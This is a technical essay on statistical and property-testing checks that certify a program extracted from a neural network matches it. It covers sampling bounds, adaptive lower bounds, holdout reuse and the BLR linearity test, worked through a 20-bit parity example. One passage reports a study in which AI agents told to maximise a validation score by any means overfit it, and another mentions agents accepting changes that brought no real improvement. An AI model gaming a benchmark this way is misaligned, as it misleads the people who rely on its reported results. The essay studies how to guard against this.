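# Can cheap consistency checks certify that a program extracted from a neural network matches it?

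## What a certificate of faithfulness has to say

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs on example inputs are correct. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any input, but working out what rule the weights implement is much harder. Program extraction is the branch of interpretability research that attempts this. The researcher starts with a trained network, N, and derives a small readable object, P, perhaps twenty lines of code, that should compute the same function. P is called the surrogate of N.

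A surrogate is attractive because a person can read it, run it by hand, edit it and sometimes prove theorems about it. But a theorem about P carries over to N only to the extent that the two match, and people can rarely establish this by testing every input. A network that takes 200 bits, for example, has more possible inputs than the Earth has atoms. In practice, people run a modest number of checks and call the surrogate faithful if it passes, but how well the checks support that claim depends on what they tested.

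### What extraction produces

The most familiar kind of surrogate is ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a pipeline called MIPS that converts recurrent networks into Python. (A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.) MIPS searches for the smallest network that learns a task, rewrites its weights into a simpler form with the same behaviour, and then looks at the hidden states. For a network that adds two binary numbers, ten thousand recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which amounts to two bits of memory. Replacing each cluster with a label turns the network into a lookup table, and a search for the shortest formula that reproduces the table yields the program. Its core, with the variables renamed, is two lines long:

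```python
out   = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
```

This is column addition with a carry. MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. Where it failed, the hidden states were often too noisy to decode exactly, or the network stored a running total in a continuous variable that no finite table could represent.

A finite automaton consists of a fixed list of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input symbol, and an output for each state. Two states are enough to track whether a string contains an even or an odd number of 1s, because a 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on this parity task and extracted automata from their hidden activations. They treated each activation vector the network reached as a state, so input strings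 that led to the same vector shared a state. When enough of these vectors coincide, the list of states becomes finite and the automaton reproduces the network's output on strings of any length.

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests in which each path from the top to an end point (a leaf) reads as an if-then rule. A surrogate tree for a loan-scoring network might contain the rule "if income is below 30,000 and debts exceed 10,000, refuse". *ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf of a surrogate tree a fidelity, which is the estimated probability that the original model makes the same prediction for inputs that reach that leaf.

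A circuit stays closer to the network because it is a subgraph, made of some of the network's own components and the connections between them, with everything else switched off. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them for each task to the smallest set of components that still did the task well. For the task of closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, 12 nodes and 9 edges remained. One neuron detects an opening quote, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, copies the type to where the string must close.

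A surrogate can also cover only part of a network. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict, from the text alone, where each attention head of another language model directs its attention. They then replaced heads with these programs. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 16% on average in the best case. That is some way from an exact match, and the figure slightly overstates how well the programs match. In one of the models, TinyLlama-1.1B, replacing up to roughly a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than deleting them, so a small rise in perplexity there is weak evidence that the programs are right.

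### Three claims that share a word

"Faithful" can mean that N and P gave the same outputs on a sample of inputs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the full translation ran to 16,201,616 lines, and pruning cut it to three. They call a pruned program causally faithful when it matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs of length up to 150. That threshold suits their aim of showing that trained transformers often contain simple algorithms, but it also allows a program to differ from its model on one input in ten.

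"Faithful" can also mean that the outputs agree on every input in a stated domain. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified that a three-edge circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 makes the same choice between a single and a double closing quote as a short symbolic program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The result has no sampling error because every prompt was checked. However, it covers only those prompts, and Somani also kept a counterexample from outside the list. Somani also verified a modified and recalibrated version of the model, in which a program had replaced an attention mechanism, rather than the original.

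Even agreement on every possible input does not show that a program describes the network's internal workings. MIPS produced two programs for the sum of the last five numbers in a list, one with its weight-simplifying steps and one without. Their outputs are identical, but one program stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up, while the other carries sums and differences of past inputs, offset by constants such as 198 and 483. The automata of van Rossem and Saxe raise the same difficulty. A network that had learned parity contained far more than the two states the task requires, and only a standard minimisation algorithm reduced them to two. The two-state machine matches the network's outputs, but it describes the internal states only if one specifies which of them to group together.

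The claim that N and P perform the same internal computation therefore needs a translation between N's activations and P's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) supplies the general theory, in which changing an internal value in N should have the same effect as the corresponding change in P. Researchers usually measure this with interchange interventions, which overwrite an internal value with the value it takes on a different input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines the usual score as the proportion of these swaps after which N and P produce the same output. The evidence for this claim, the most ambitious of these, is therefore normally also a percentage measured on a sample.

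Which claim a person needs depends on how they will use P. They can ignore the internals if they plan to run P instead of N, but not if they want to predict what happens to N after an edit to its weights.

### Matching the network and doing the task well

None of the claims above is about how well N performs the task. High agreement with the network does not guarantee high accuracy on the task, or vice versa.

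*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows how much they can differ. Eshbaugh trained a small network on a dataset of medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions as a surrogate and another directly to the data as a baseline. All scores are R², the share of variance a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate against the network's predictions | 0.92 |
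| Network against the true costs | 0.87 |
| Baseline against the true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate against the true costs | 0.67 |

A surrogate that tracks the network closely is thus worse at the task than a straight-line fit made without the network. Eshbaugh attributes the loss to the parts of the network's function that the surrogate does not capture. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the baseline is also linear and still reaches 0.78. Presumably the surrogate also reproduces some of the network's errors, as a faithful copy should. The experiment involves one weak kind of surrogate and small networks, so the size of the gap may not generalise, but the distinction between matching the network and performing well on the task does not depend on the data.

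For yes-or-no outputs, the rate at which P disagrees with N limits how far apart their accuracies can be. Suppose N is wrong on a fraction e of inputs and P disagrees with N on a fraction d. P is wrong exactly when N is wrong and P agrees with it, or when N is right and P disagrees. P's error rate therefore lies between |e − d| and e + d. If N is right on 95% of inputs and the two disagree on 3%, P is right on between 92% and 98%. But the disagreement rate doesn't show which of the two is more accurate.

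Confusing the two quantities does more damage in the other direction, when people prove that P is correct and treat the proof as evidence about N. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language with built-in theorem proving, to prove that their extracted adder gives the right sum for every pair of ten-bit numbers. The proof relates the program to addition and doesn't involve the network. The evidence that the network adds correctly was a perfect score on a test batch of 65,536 samples, which covers at most a sixteenth of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) pairs of ten-bit numbers. A similar question applies to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because the pruning procedure keeps whatever achieves a low loss on the task, whether or not the full model gives the same output on each input. Somani makes this distinction explicitly, calling a circuit optimised only against a reference program a task circuit,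 which need not be the model's own mechanism.

The procedure in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) uses one check to establish that the extracted formula is faithful to the network on all declared inputs, and a separate check to compare the formula with the target concept. The second check can end in a proof of equivalence, a confirmed counterexample or an inconclusive result. Reports of faithfulness should include inconclusive results more often than they do.

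### The vocabulary of a guarantee

Suppose inputs come from a probability distribution D. The disagreement rate is the probability that N and P give different outputs on an input drawn from it:

d(N, P) = Pr[N(x) ≠ P(x)], with x drawn from D.

The rate for a given pair depends on D. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) therefore defines fidelity as agreement under a specified evaluation distribution. An average can hide a region of poor agreement if the distribution gives that region little weight. In an example from the paper, simple surrogates were fitted around chosen inputs of a small classifier. The mean squared disagreement in predicted probability was 0.0536 over the whole sampled neighbourhood, but 0.1094 close to the chosen inputs, which were the ones to be explained.

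For numerical outputs, a certificate can instead bound the worst-case difference, which is the largest value of |N(x) − P(x)| over the domain. This number does not depend on how the inputs are weighted, but testing only some of the inputs cannot give an upper bound on it without further knowledge about N, such as a limit on how fast its output can change. The tolerance ε is the largest disagreement rate or output difference that a certificate allows.

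The number of queries measures how much work a check takes. A query is normally one evaluation of the network on a chosen input. A person with black-box access can only make these queries and see the outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) uses "white-box access" to mean full access to the model, which for a network includes its weights and activations. With white-box access, a query can also mean reading a single weight.

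A check that uses little compute is nearly always randomised, so it can fail a program that matches the network or pass one that doesn't. Completeness guarantees that a matching program passes with at least a stated probability. Soundness guarantees that a program that disagrees with the network by more than the tolerance fails with at least a stated probability. A property tester is a randomised procedure that offers both guarantees after looking at only a small part of the object. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) sets both probabilities at two thirds, the usual convention. Repeating a test quickly makes it more reliable. If the test never fails a matching program, five independent runs cut the maximum chance of passing one that exceeds the tolerance from 1/3 to 1/243.

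If a pair disagrees on some inputs, but on a fraction of inputs smaller than ε, neither guarantee applies and the pair may pass or fail. A test with 95% confidence rejects a bad pair in at least 95 runs out of 100. This does not mean that a pair that passes has a 95% probability of being good, because that probability also depends on how often the extraction method produces bad surrogates.

### What the certificate must state

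In computer security, proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that it is safe, so the recipient can check the proof instead of trusting the sender. *BlockCert* (2025) applies this idea to extraction by attaching to each extracted mechanism a certificate that a small verifier can check automatically. For a statement about N and P to work this way, a reader must be able to tell from the document alone what would make the statement false, which requires at least the following.

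- The exact objects, down to the arithmetic. The proofs of Somani concern a version of the circuit in exact real or rational numbers, and separate tests guard the step from there to the rounded arithmetic of the running software.
- The domain of inputs, and the distribution over it if the claim is about a rate.
- Which outputs count. The quote circuit settles a choice between two tokens and leaves the rest of the model's vocabulary out of account.
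- The tolerance, and whether it limits an average or a worst case.
- The confidence, with the source of the randomness. A proof over the whole domain needs none.
- The kind of access, and the number of queries made.
- For a claim about internal computation, the abstraction map, meaning the function that translates the network's activations into the surrogate's states, and the interventions tried.

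Much published work on extraction states some of these and leaves the reader to guess the rest. A formal proof would simplify several of them, but according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that give formal guarantees about circuits and whole models are hard to scale to modern transformers and currently operate on small models. People working with larger models therefore rely on consistency checks.

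### A 20-bit example

A small artificial case lets us compare such checks on equal terms. The inputs are the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. The surrogate P outputs the parity of five fixed bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network N gives the same output as P unless the first ten bits of the input are all 1, in which case it gives the opposite output.

Ten bits are then fixed and ten are free, so P and N disagree on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, the disagreement rate is 1,024/1,048,576 = 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%. The worst-case difference is 1, the largest possible for a one-bit output. Whether P counts as faithful to N therefore depends on what the certificate is meant to guarantee.

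| Claim about N and P | True? |
|---|---|
| They agree on at least 90% of uniformly random inputs | Yes |
| They agree on at least 99% of uniformly random inputs | Yes |
| They agree on at least 99.99% of uniformly random inputs | No |
| They agree on every input whose first bit is 0 | Yes |
| They agree on every input | No |

If the task was to compute the parity of those five bits, P, unlike N, does it perfectly. We could prove that P computes parity, but the proof would provide no information about the 1,024 inputs.

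In this deliberately tiny example, a computer could test every input in moments, and a solver could find the exception from a description of N. With 200 bits instead of 20, testing every input would be impossible, but the same ten-bit trigger would still produce a disagreement rate of 1/1,024. Parity is also a useful test case because it obeys an exact algebraic rule: adding two inputs bit by bit, without carrying, adds their outputs in the same way. A check can look for violations of that rule without using P.

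Someone who has only N and P, and doesn't know about the first ten bits, has to choose which checks to run and how many queries to allow. Which quick checks would expose the disagreement, how many queries would they take, and what would passing them prove?

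## Comparing network and surrogate on random inputs

The simplest check is to draw inputs at random from the distribution D, run the network N and the program P on each, and count how often their outputs differ. This needs only black-box access and works for any kind of surrogate. A more sophisticated check is worth using only if it takes fewer queries or proves something stronger.

### When every sample agrees

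Suppose N and P disagree at a rate of exactly ε. A single random input then shows agreement with probability 1 − ε, and m independent inputs all show agreement with probability (1 − ε)^m. Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), that probability is at most e^(−εm). An auditor who wants it to be no more than δ therefore needs

m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

inputs. If the true rate is higher than ε, a clean run is less likely still, so m clean samples rule out every rate of ε or more with confidence 1 − δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, turns the formula around: if m fresh examples produce no errors, the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/m. For 95% confidence, that is roughly 3/m.

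In the 20-bit example, ε is 1/1,024, so the formula gives 3,068 samples. Solving (1 − 1/1,024)^m ≤ 0.05 exactly gives 3,067. With 1,000 samples the auditor would miss the trigger 38% of the time, and with 100 samples, 91% of the time.

The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the domain. The 3,067 samples give the same guarantee for 20-bit inputs, where they cover 0.3% of the domain, as for 200-bit inputs, where they cover almost none of it. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% in the example increases the count only to 14,141, but a small tolerance requires far more samples. An auditor can establish agreement on at least 90% of inputs, the level that Huang and colleagues required of their pruned programs, with 29 samples and no disagreements, while limiting disagreement to one input in a million takes about three million.

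This assumes that the auditor draws the inputs independently from D, which is easy for random bit strings and harder for text. Somani's first dataset of prompts for a GPT-2-sized model had 128 rows, which Somani later found were 16 templates repeated eight times each. If 128 independent prompts all pass, the failure rate is below 2.3% with 95% confidence. With 16 prompts, the limit is 17%.

### When some samples disagree

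If the disagreement rate is p, the number of disagreements among m independent samples follows a binomial distribution. After seeing k of them, the auditor looks for the largest p that would still produce k or fewer with probability at least δ:

Σ C(m, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(m−j) ≥ δ, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. This value of p is the exact upper limit on the disagreement rate, and a computer finds it in an instant. One disagreement among 3,067 samples raises the 95% limit from 0.098% to 0.155%. An auditor who plans to allow one disagreement and still wants a limit of 1/1,024 needs about 4,860 samples.

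The usual shortcuts work badly when disagreements are rare. Many people report the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford objects that this interval has zero width when the sample contains no disagreements, even though a finite sample can't prove a perfect match. A safer formula adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the observed rate. It is valid at every rate, but it doesn't use the fact that the count varies little when the rate is near zero. For 3,067 samples with no disagreements, it gives a limit of 2.2%, more than twenty times the exact limit. Lowering it to 1/1,024 would take 1.57 million samples, more than the number of inputs in the domain.

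### Accepting a surrogate that is nearly right

Failing P at the first disagreement often rejects surrogates that are good enough. A surrogate that disagrees with the network at half the tolerated rate, 1/2,048, passes the 3,067-sample test only 22% of the time. Even at a tenth of the tolerated rate, it fails about one time in four.

*Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) introduced testers that must also accept objects close to having the property. To apply this to N and P, the auditor chooses two disagreement rates, θ and θ + η. The test should pass any pair whose rate is at or below θ and fail any pair whose rate is above θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Pairs in between may pass or fail.

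The number of samples needed depends on how far apart the two rates, θ and θ + η, are relative to their size. If pairs disagree at a small rate p, the number of disagreements in m samples has a mean of pm and a standard deviation of about √(pm). To tell the two rates apart, the difference between their means, ηm, has to be a few times larger than the standard deviation, so m must be of the order of (θ + η)/η². This reduces to 1/η when θ is zero. When θ is half the upper rate, m is still proportional to one over the upper rate, but with a larger constant. In the 20-bit example, a test that passes pairs at 1/2,048 and fails them at 1/1,024, each with 95% reliability, takes about 32,200 samples, ten times as many as the test that allows no disagreements. A pair passes if it has at most 22 disagreements.

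The number of samples needed rises steeply as the gap narrows. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) consider a threshold of 10%, a gap of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. A standard bound, 12 ln(1/δ)/η², requires over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours of GPU time on a 152-layer image network. They give this figure to motivate their tool, PROVERO, which reaches a decision with fewer samples in practice. The bound is also very loose here, as a direct binomial calculation gives about two million. Even two million queries is a lot for distinguishing 10% from 10.1%, a difference few users of a surrogate would care about.

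### Why choosing the inputs cleverly does not help

An auditor who chooses each input based on the earlier answers can improve on random inputs by at most a small constant factor when the disagreements could be anywhere, and the proof is short.

For any surrogate P, we can build N by copying P and changing its output on a random set S that contains a fraction ε of the inputs. The auditor knows P and may make q queries to N by any method, adaptive or not. Until a query lands in S, N answers as a perfect copy of P would, so the auditor makes the same queries they would make to a perfect copy. Once we fix any coin tosses the method uses, the queries it would make to a perfect copy form a list of q inputs that does not depend on S. Each input on the list has probability ε of being in S, so the probability that at least one of them is in S is at most qε.

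If none of the q queries lands on an input where this pair disagrees, the auditor can't distinguish it from a perfect match and must give the same verdict. A method that always passes a perfect match therefore catches this pair with probability at most qε. Catching it 95% of the time takes at least 0.95/ε queries, or 973 when ε is 1/1,024. Random sampling needs 3,067, so any such black-box method could reduce the number of queries by at most about two thirds. To be certain of finding at least one of 1,024 arbitrary disagreements among the 20-bit inputs, an auditor would have to test 1,047,553 inputs, all but 1,023.

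Even if the method may occasionally fail a perfect match, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Fischer (2024), in *A basic lower bound for property testing*, proves this for every property that some objects have and others are far from having. Fischer deals with adaptive queries in the same way, then puts the errors where the given method is least likely to query. Each method therefore fails on some particular network, and S need not be random. Bshouty and Goldreich (2024), in *On properties that are non-trivial to test*, a note first posted in 2022, had proved the same bound for properties that relatively few objects have. Their result already covers the comparison with a fixed P, because only one table of outputs matches P.

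Real disagreements need not be arbitrary, so an auditor may be able to find them with fewer queries than the theorem's bound. In the 20-bit example, the trigger is a simple pattern, and an auditor who started with the string of twenty 1s would find it in one query. Any black-box check that reliably finds disagreements with far fewer than 1/ε queries must rely on an assumption about where they are, and a good certificate states that assumption. The theorem also does not cover auditors with white-box access, who can learn from the weights.

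### Revising the surrogate after a failure

When a check fails, people usually repair the surrogate and try again. Suppose a developer adds a special case to P for the input that failed, and the auditor reruns the same 3,067 inputs. A pass now means very little, because patching each failure could produce a program that matches N on all 3,067 inputs and nowhere else. Dividing δ by the number of attempts, the usual correction for repeated testing, does not fix this. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that this correction fails on a reused test set when each new candidate depends on the earlier results.

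Fresh inputs for every attempt remove the dependence, but each attempt is still another chance for a bad surrogate to get through. At 5% per attempt, ten bad surrogates in a row have up to a 40% chance that at least one of them passes. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, solved this problem for algorithms that learn by asking whether their current hypothesis is exactly right. Such a question is called an equivalence query, and a negative answer comes with a counterexample. Where nobody can answer it, Angluin simulates the i-th query by comparing the hypothesis with the target on

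q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random examples, rounded up. If the i-th surrogate disagrees with N at a rate of ε or more, it passes with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ however many attempts there are, so nobody has to fix the number in advance.

Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, showed that the sample can grow much more slowly. They give the i-th attempt a share of δ/(i(i + 1)), which also adds up to δ, and the term i · ln 2 becomes ln(i(i + 1)). For the 20-bit example at 95% confidence, the two schedules give these sample sizes:

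| Attempt | Angluin | Yarullin and Obiedkov |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,778 | 3,778 |
| 10 | 10,166 | 7,881 |
| 100 | 74,046 | 12,510 |

These are maximums, since the auditor can stop an attempt at the first disagreement. Angluin's schedule needs slightly fewer queries on the second, third and fourth attempts, so an auditor who expects to make only a few repairs can use it without needing extra queries. In Yarullin and Obiedkov's experiments on learning logical rules from 80 artificial datasets, their schedule reduced the average number of queries from about 91,000 to 44,000.

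### When fresh inputs run out

The auditor can generate as many random bit strings as needed and only has to run N on each one. But if D is, for example, the distribution of real loan applications, the auditor may have one collection of them and no way to get more.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing test inputs can weaken a test. If whoever writes P has learned at most k bits from the test inputs, at most 2^k different surrogates can result. The chance that some bad surrogate passes is then at most 2^k times the chance for a single bad one chosen in advance. For a test that allows no disagreements, the auditor can compensate by increasing the sample to (ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2)/ε.

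In the 20-bit example, each counterexample the author sees is a 20-bit string, so after nine failures the tenth surrogate may depend on 180 bits. A reusable set that covers all the possibilities needs about 131,000 inputs, which is more than the fresh inputs Angluin's schedule uses for all ten attempts (at most about 70,000). If the auditor instead keeps the failing inputs secret, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, the author sees nothing but failures before each new attempt. Ten attempts can then produce only ten surrogates, so one reused set of 5,426 inputs is enough, although the author has to find the faults using other data.

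In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify a system and keep the changes that do better on a fixed benchmark. Their method tells the agent only which change, if any, it has accepted, and spreads the allowed error over every possible history of such decisions. They tested it with a language model that proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. Under the other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. Under theirs, every accepted change brought a real improvement, and the final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

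In practice, reusing validation data often does less harm than the worst case suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight datasets, then compressed each agent's strategy into a short prompt for a new agent that had never seen the validation data. With prompts of 32 tokens, the new agents largely matched the original performance, which suggests that the strategies contained little information specific to the validation set. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

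An author who adds an exception to P for every failure is writing the test set into the program. Correcting a general rule instead keeps P short, and a short program has little room to memorise test inputs.

### Somani's held-out gates

Somani's attempts to extract circuits from the GPT-2-sized model show how much fresh inputs can matter. One task was again the closing quote, and the other was choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket. Somani selected each circuit on one set of prompts, then scored it once on an unused set, called a gate. The gate then counted as development data, so the next attempt needed a new one.

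The table gives the scores at the three gates, with the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate that each score supports.

| Prompts used for selection | Prompts in the gate | Quote circuit | Limit | Bracket circuit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 correct | 1.16% | 247 correct | 6.05% |
| 512 | 256 | 256 correct | 1.16% | 255 correct | 1.84% |
| 768 | 512 | 511 correct | 0.92% | 512 correct | 0.58% |

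A deterministic program generated the prompts, so these limits hold only if we treat each gate as a random draw from the prompts of interest. Each limit also has its own 5% risk of being wrong. For all six to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be looser, and the tightest rises from 0.58% to 0.93%.

The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. If its true failure rate were 9 in 256, it would answer 256 independent prompts correctly only about once in 10,000 tries. The perfect score on the selection prompts therefore almost certainly resulted from the selection. An auditor who applied the zero-failure formula to that score would have reported an upper limit of 1.16% on the failure rate, about a third of the 3.5% observed on the new prompts.

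The quote circuits passed two gates, but at the third, one of them, with 17 edges, failed on one prompt. This is not very surprising, because a circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 passes a 256-prompt gate 61% of the time.

Before the last gate, Somani also changed the selection rule to rank circuits by the margin of their worst decision, widest first. The bracket circuit then got all 512 prompts right, but it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The strongest statistical result in the series therefore comes from a circuit that hardly explains anything, because it leaves out so little of the network. Even this result only caps the disagreement rate at 0.58%, about six times the rate in the 20-bit example.

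## Testing for algebraic structure with a few queries

Random comparison checks N against P's answers and works equally well whether or not those answers follow a pattern. In the 20-bit example, P's answers follow the addition rule for parities. Any network that matches P must also obey this rule, so an auditor can look for violations by querying N alone.

### The linearity test

For two bit strings x and y, x + y means their sum without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0 in every position. A function f from n-bit strings to single bits is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. The linear functions are exactly the parities, one for each set of positions, so there are 2ⁿ of them. (The empty set gives the function that always outputs 0.)

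Checking every pair of 20-bit strings would take about a trillion comparisons. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed checking random pairs instead. A round of their test, now usually called the BLR test, goes as follows:

1. Draw x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query N at x, y and x + y.
3. Reject N if N(x) + N(y) ≠ N(x + y).

A linear function passes every round. Any other function fails at a rate that depends on δ, its distance from linearity, which is the smallest disagreement rate between it and any linear function on uniformly random inputs. Let L be the linear function nearest to N, and call an input bad if N and L differ on it. If none of the three inputs in a round is bad, N gives the same outputs as L and passes. Each input on its own is uniformly random, so it is bad with probability δ. The chance that at least one of the three is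 bad is therefore at most 3δ, and so is the chance of rejection.

For a lower bound we have to count the rejections exactly. Each bad input flips one of the three outputs, so N fails the round if one or all three inputs are bad. It passes if two are, because the two errors cancel. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of exactly one, two and three bad inputs. The expected number of bad inputs is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 3δ. Any two of the three inputs are independent of each other, so the expected number of bad pairs is p₂ + 3p₃ = 3δ². Eliminating p₂ gives

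Pr[reject] = p₁ + p₃ = 3δ − 6δ² + 4p₃,

a formula that appears, in slightly different notation, in Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues' *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. Since p₃ can't be negative, N fails each round with probability at least 3δ − 6δ².

In the 20-bit example, P is the linear function nearest to N, because every other parity differs from P on half of all inputs. The bad inputs are the strings that start with ten 1s. If x and y both start with ten 1s, x + y starts with ten 0s, so the three inputs are never all bad and p₃ is zero. N therefore fails a round with probability exactly 3/1,024 − 6/1,024², or about 0.292%. To catch it with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1,024 rounds, or 3,072 queries.

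The bound 3δ − 6δ² becomes useless for networks that are nowhere near linear. It peaks at δ = 1/4 and falls back to zero at δ = 1/2, which is roughly the distance of a completely random function. Bellare and colleagues dealt with these cases using Fourier analysis, which here means writing a function as a weighted sum of parities. Let h(x) be 1 when N(x) is 0, and −1 when N(x) is 1. A round passes when h(x)·h(y)·h(x + y) is 1 and fails when it is −1, so

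Pr[reject] = ½(1 − the average of h(x)·h(y)·h(x + y)).

With the parities in the same ±1 form, the weight of each parity in h is one minus twice its disagreement rate with N, so the largest weight is 1 − 2δ. The squares of the weights add up to 1, and the average in the formula equals the sum of their cubes. That sum is at most the largest weight times the sum of the squares, which is 1 − 2δ. Substituting this bound into the formula gives Pr[reject] ≥ δ.

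There is little room left to improve this bound. Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie, in *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, improved it for every δ between 1/4 and 1/2, but only by about one part in ten million at δ = 0.4. A separate counting argument by Bellare and colleagues is more useful to an auditor because it shows that any function at distance 1/4 or more fails a round with probability at least 45/128, or about 35%. Seven rounds, or 21 queries, are enough to catch such a function with 95% confidence.

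These bounds apply to bits, and a high pass rate can be misleading in other kinds of arithmetic. Bellare and colleagues describe an example by Coppersmith, a function that rounds numbers modulo m to the nearest multiple of 3, where m is itself a multiple of 3. The function disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs, but it fails only 2/9 of rounds, those in which x and y both leave a remainder of 1 or both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An auditor who tolerated failures in a quarter of the rounds, perhaps to allow for noise, would usually accept this function as roughly linear.

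### Why it saves no queries

Direct comparison needed 3,067 queries in the example, five fewer than the linearity test. The two numbers are close because each query in a BLR round is a uniformly random input, as likely to be bad as a query in a direct comparison. A round of three queries therefore rejects with probability at most 3δ. The general lower bound of order 1/ε also applies to structure tests.

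Using more queries per round doesn't help either. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) discusses a k-point test, which draws k − 1 random inputs and checks that their outputs add up to the output at the sum of the inputs. The chance of finding a violation in a round grows roughly in proportion to k, but so does the number of queries.

If the auditor can run P, direct comparison is the better test. But the linearity test doesn't need a trusted copy of P, which was important for its original purpose of checking software. In *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015) test a program that should multiply n-bit integers by a constant b. Their checks use only addition, comparison and shifts of binary digits, so the tester never has to multiply by b. One check is that the program's answers for x and 2ⁿ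 − x add up to b·2ⁿ. Another splits a random x into two random parts, corrects for overflow and checks that the answers for the parts add up to the answer for x.

Working without a trusted multiplier can take many more queries. For a 3/4 chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth of inputs, their worked example uses 96 rounds of the first check and about 709 of the second, or roughly 2,300 queries. Someone with a trusted multiplier could get the same chance by comparing outputs on 11 inputs. Devadas and Rubinfeld aimed for a simple proof and acknowledge that other analyses have better constants, but even with a perfect analysis, the checks could not need many fewer queries than direct comparison.

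In program extraction, P usually takes far less compute to run than N, so avoiding running P saves little. The linearity test is more useful before P exists. If N fails several of the first seven rounds, searching for a parity that matches it closely is pointless. A pass also makes it possible to correct individual answers. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the answer at one input can be computed from the program's answers at random related inputs.

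### Finding out which linear function it is

A network that computes the parity of all 20 bits passes every round of the linearity test but disagrees with P on half of all inputs. A pass is evidence that N is close to some linear function, but, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) points out, it doesn't identify which of the 2ⁿ linear functions that is. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) therefore treats the BLR test as a preprocessing step that rejects functions far from linear, leaving later tests to check whether the linear function is one we care about.

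The later tests need few additional runs. Suppose N is within 1/1,024 of a linear function L other than P. L and P differ on exactly half of all inputs, so N agrees with P on at most 1/2 + 1/1,024 of them. The chance that five random comparisons all show agreement is then at most 3.2%. The auditor can reuse inputs from five rounds of the linearity test, so these comparisons require five runs of P and no new queries to N.

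A network that disagrees with P on at least 1/1,024 of inputs either disagrees with every linear function on at least that fraction or is close to a linear function other than P. The 1,024 rounds catch the first kind, and the five comparisons catch the second, each at least 95% of the time. The chance of missing such a network is therefore at most 5%, not the sum of the two tests' error probabilities.

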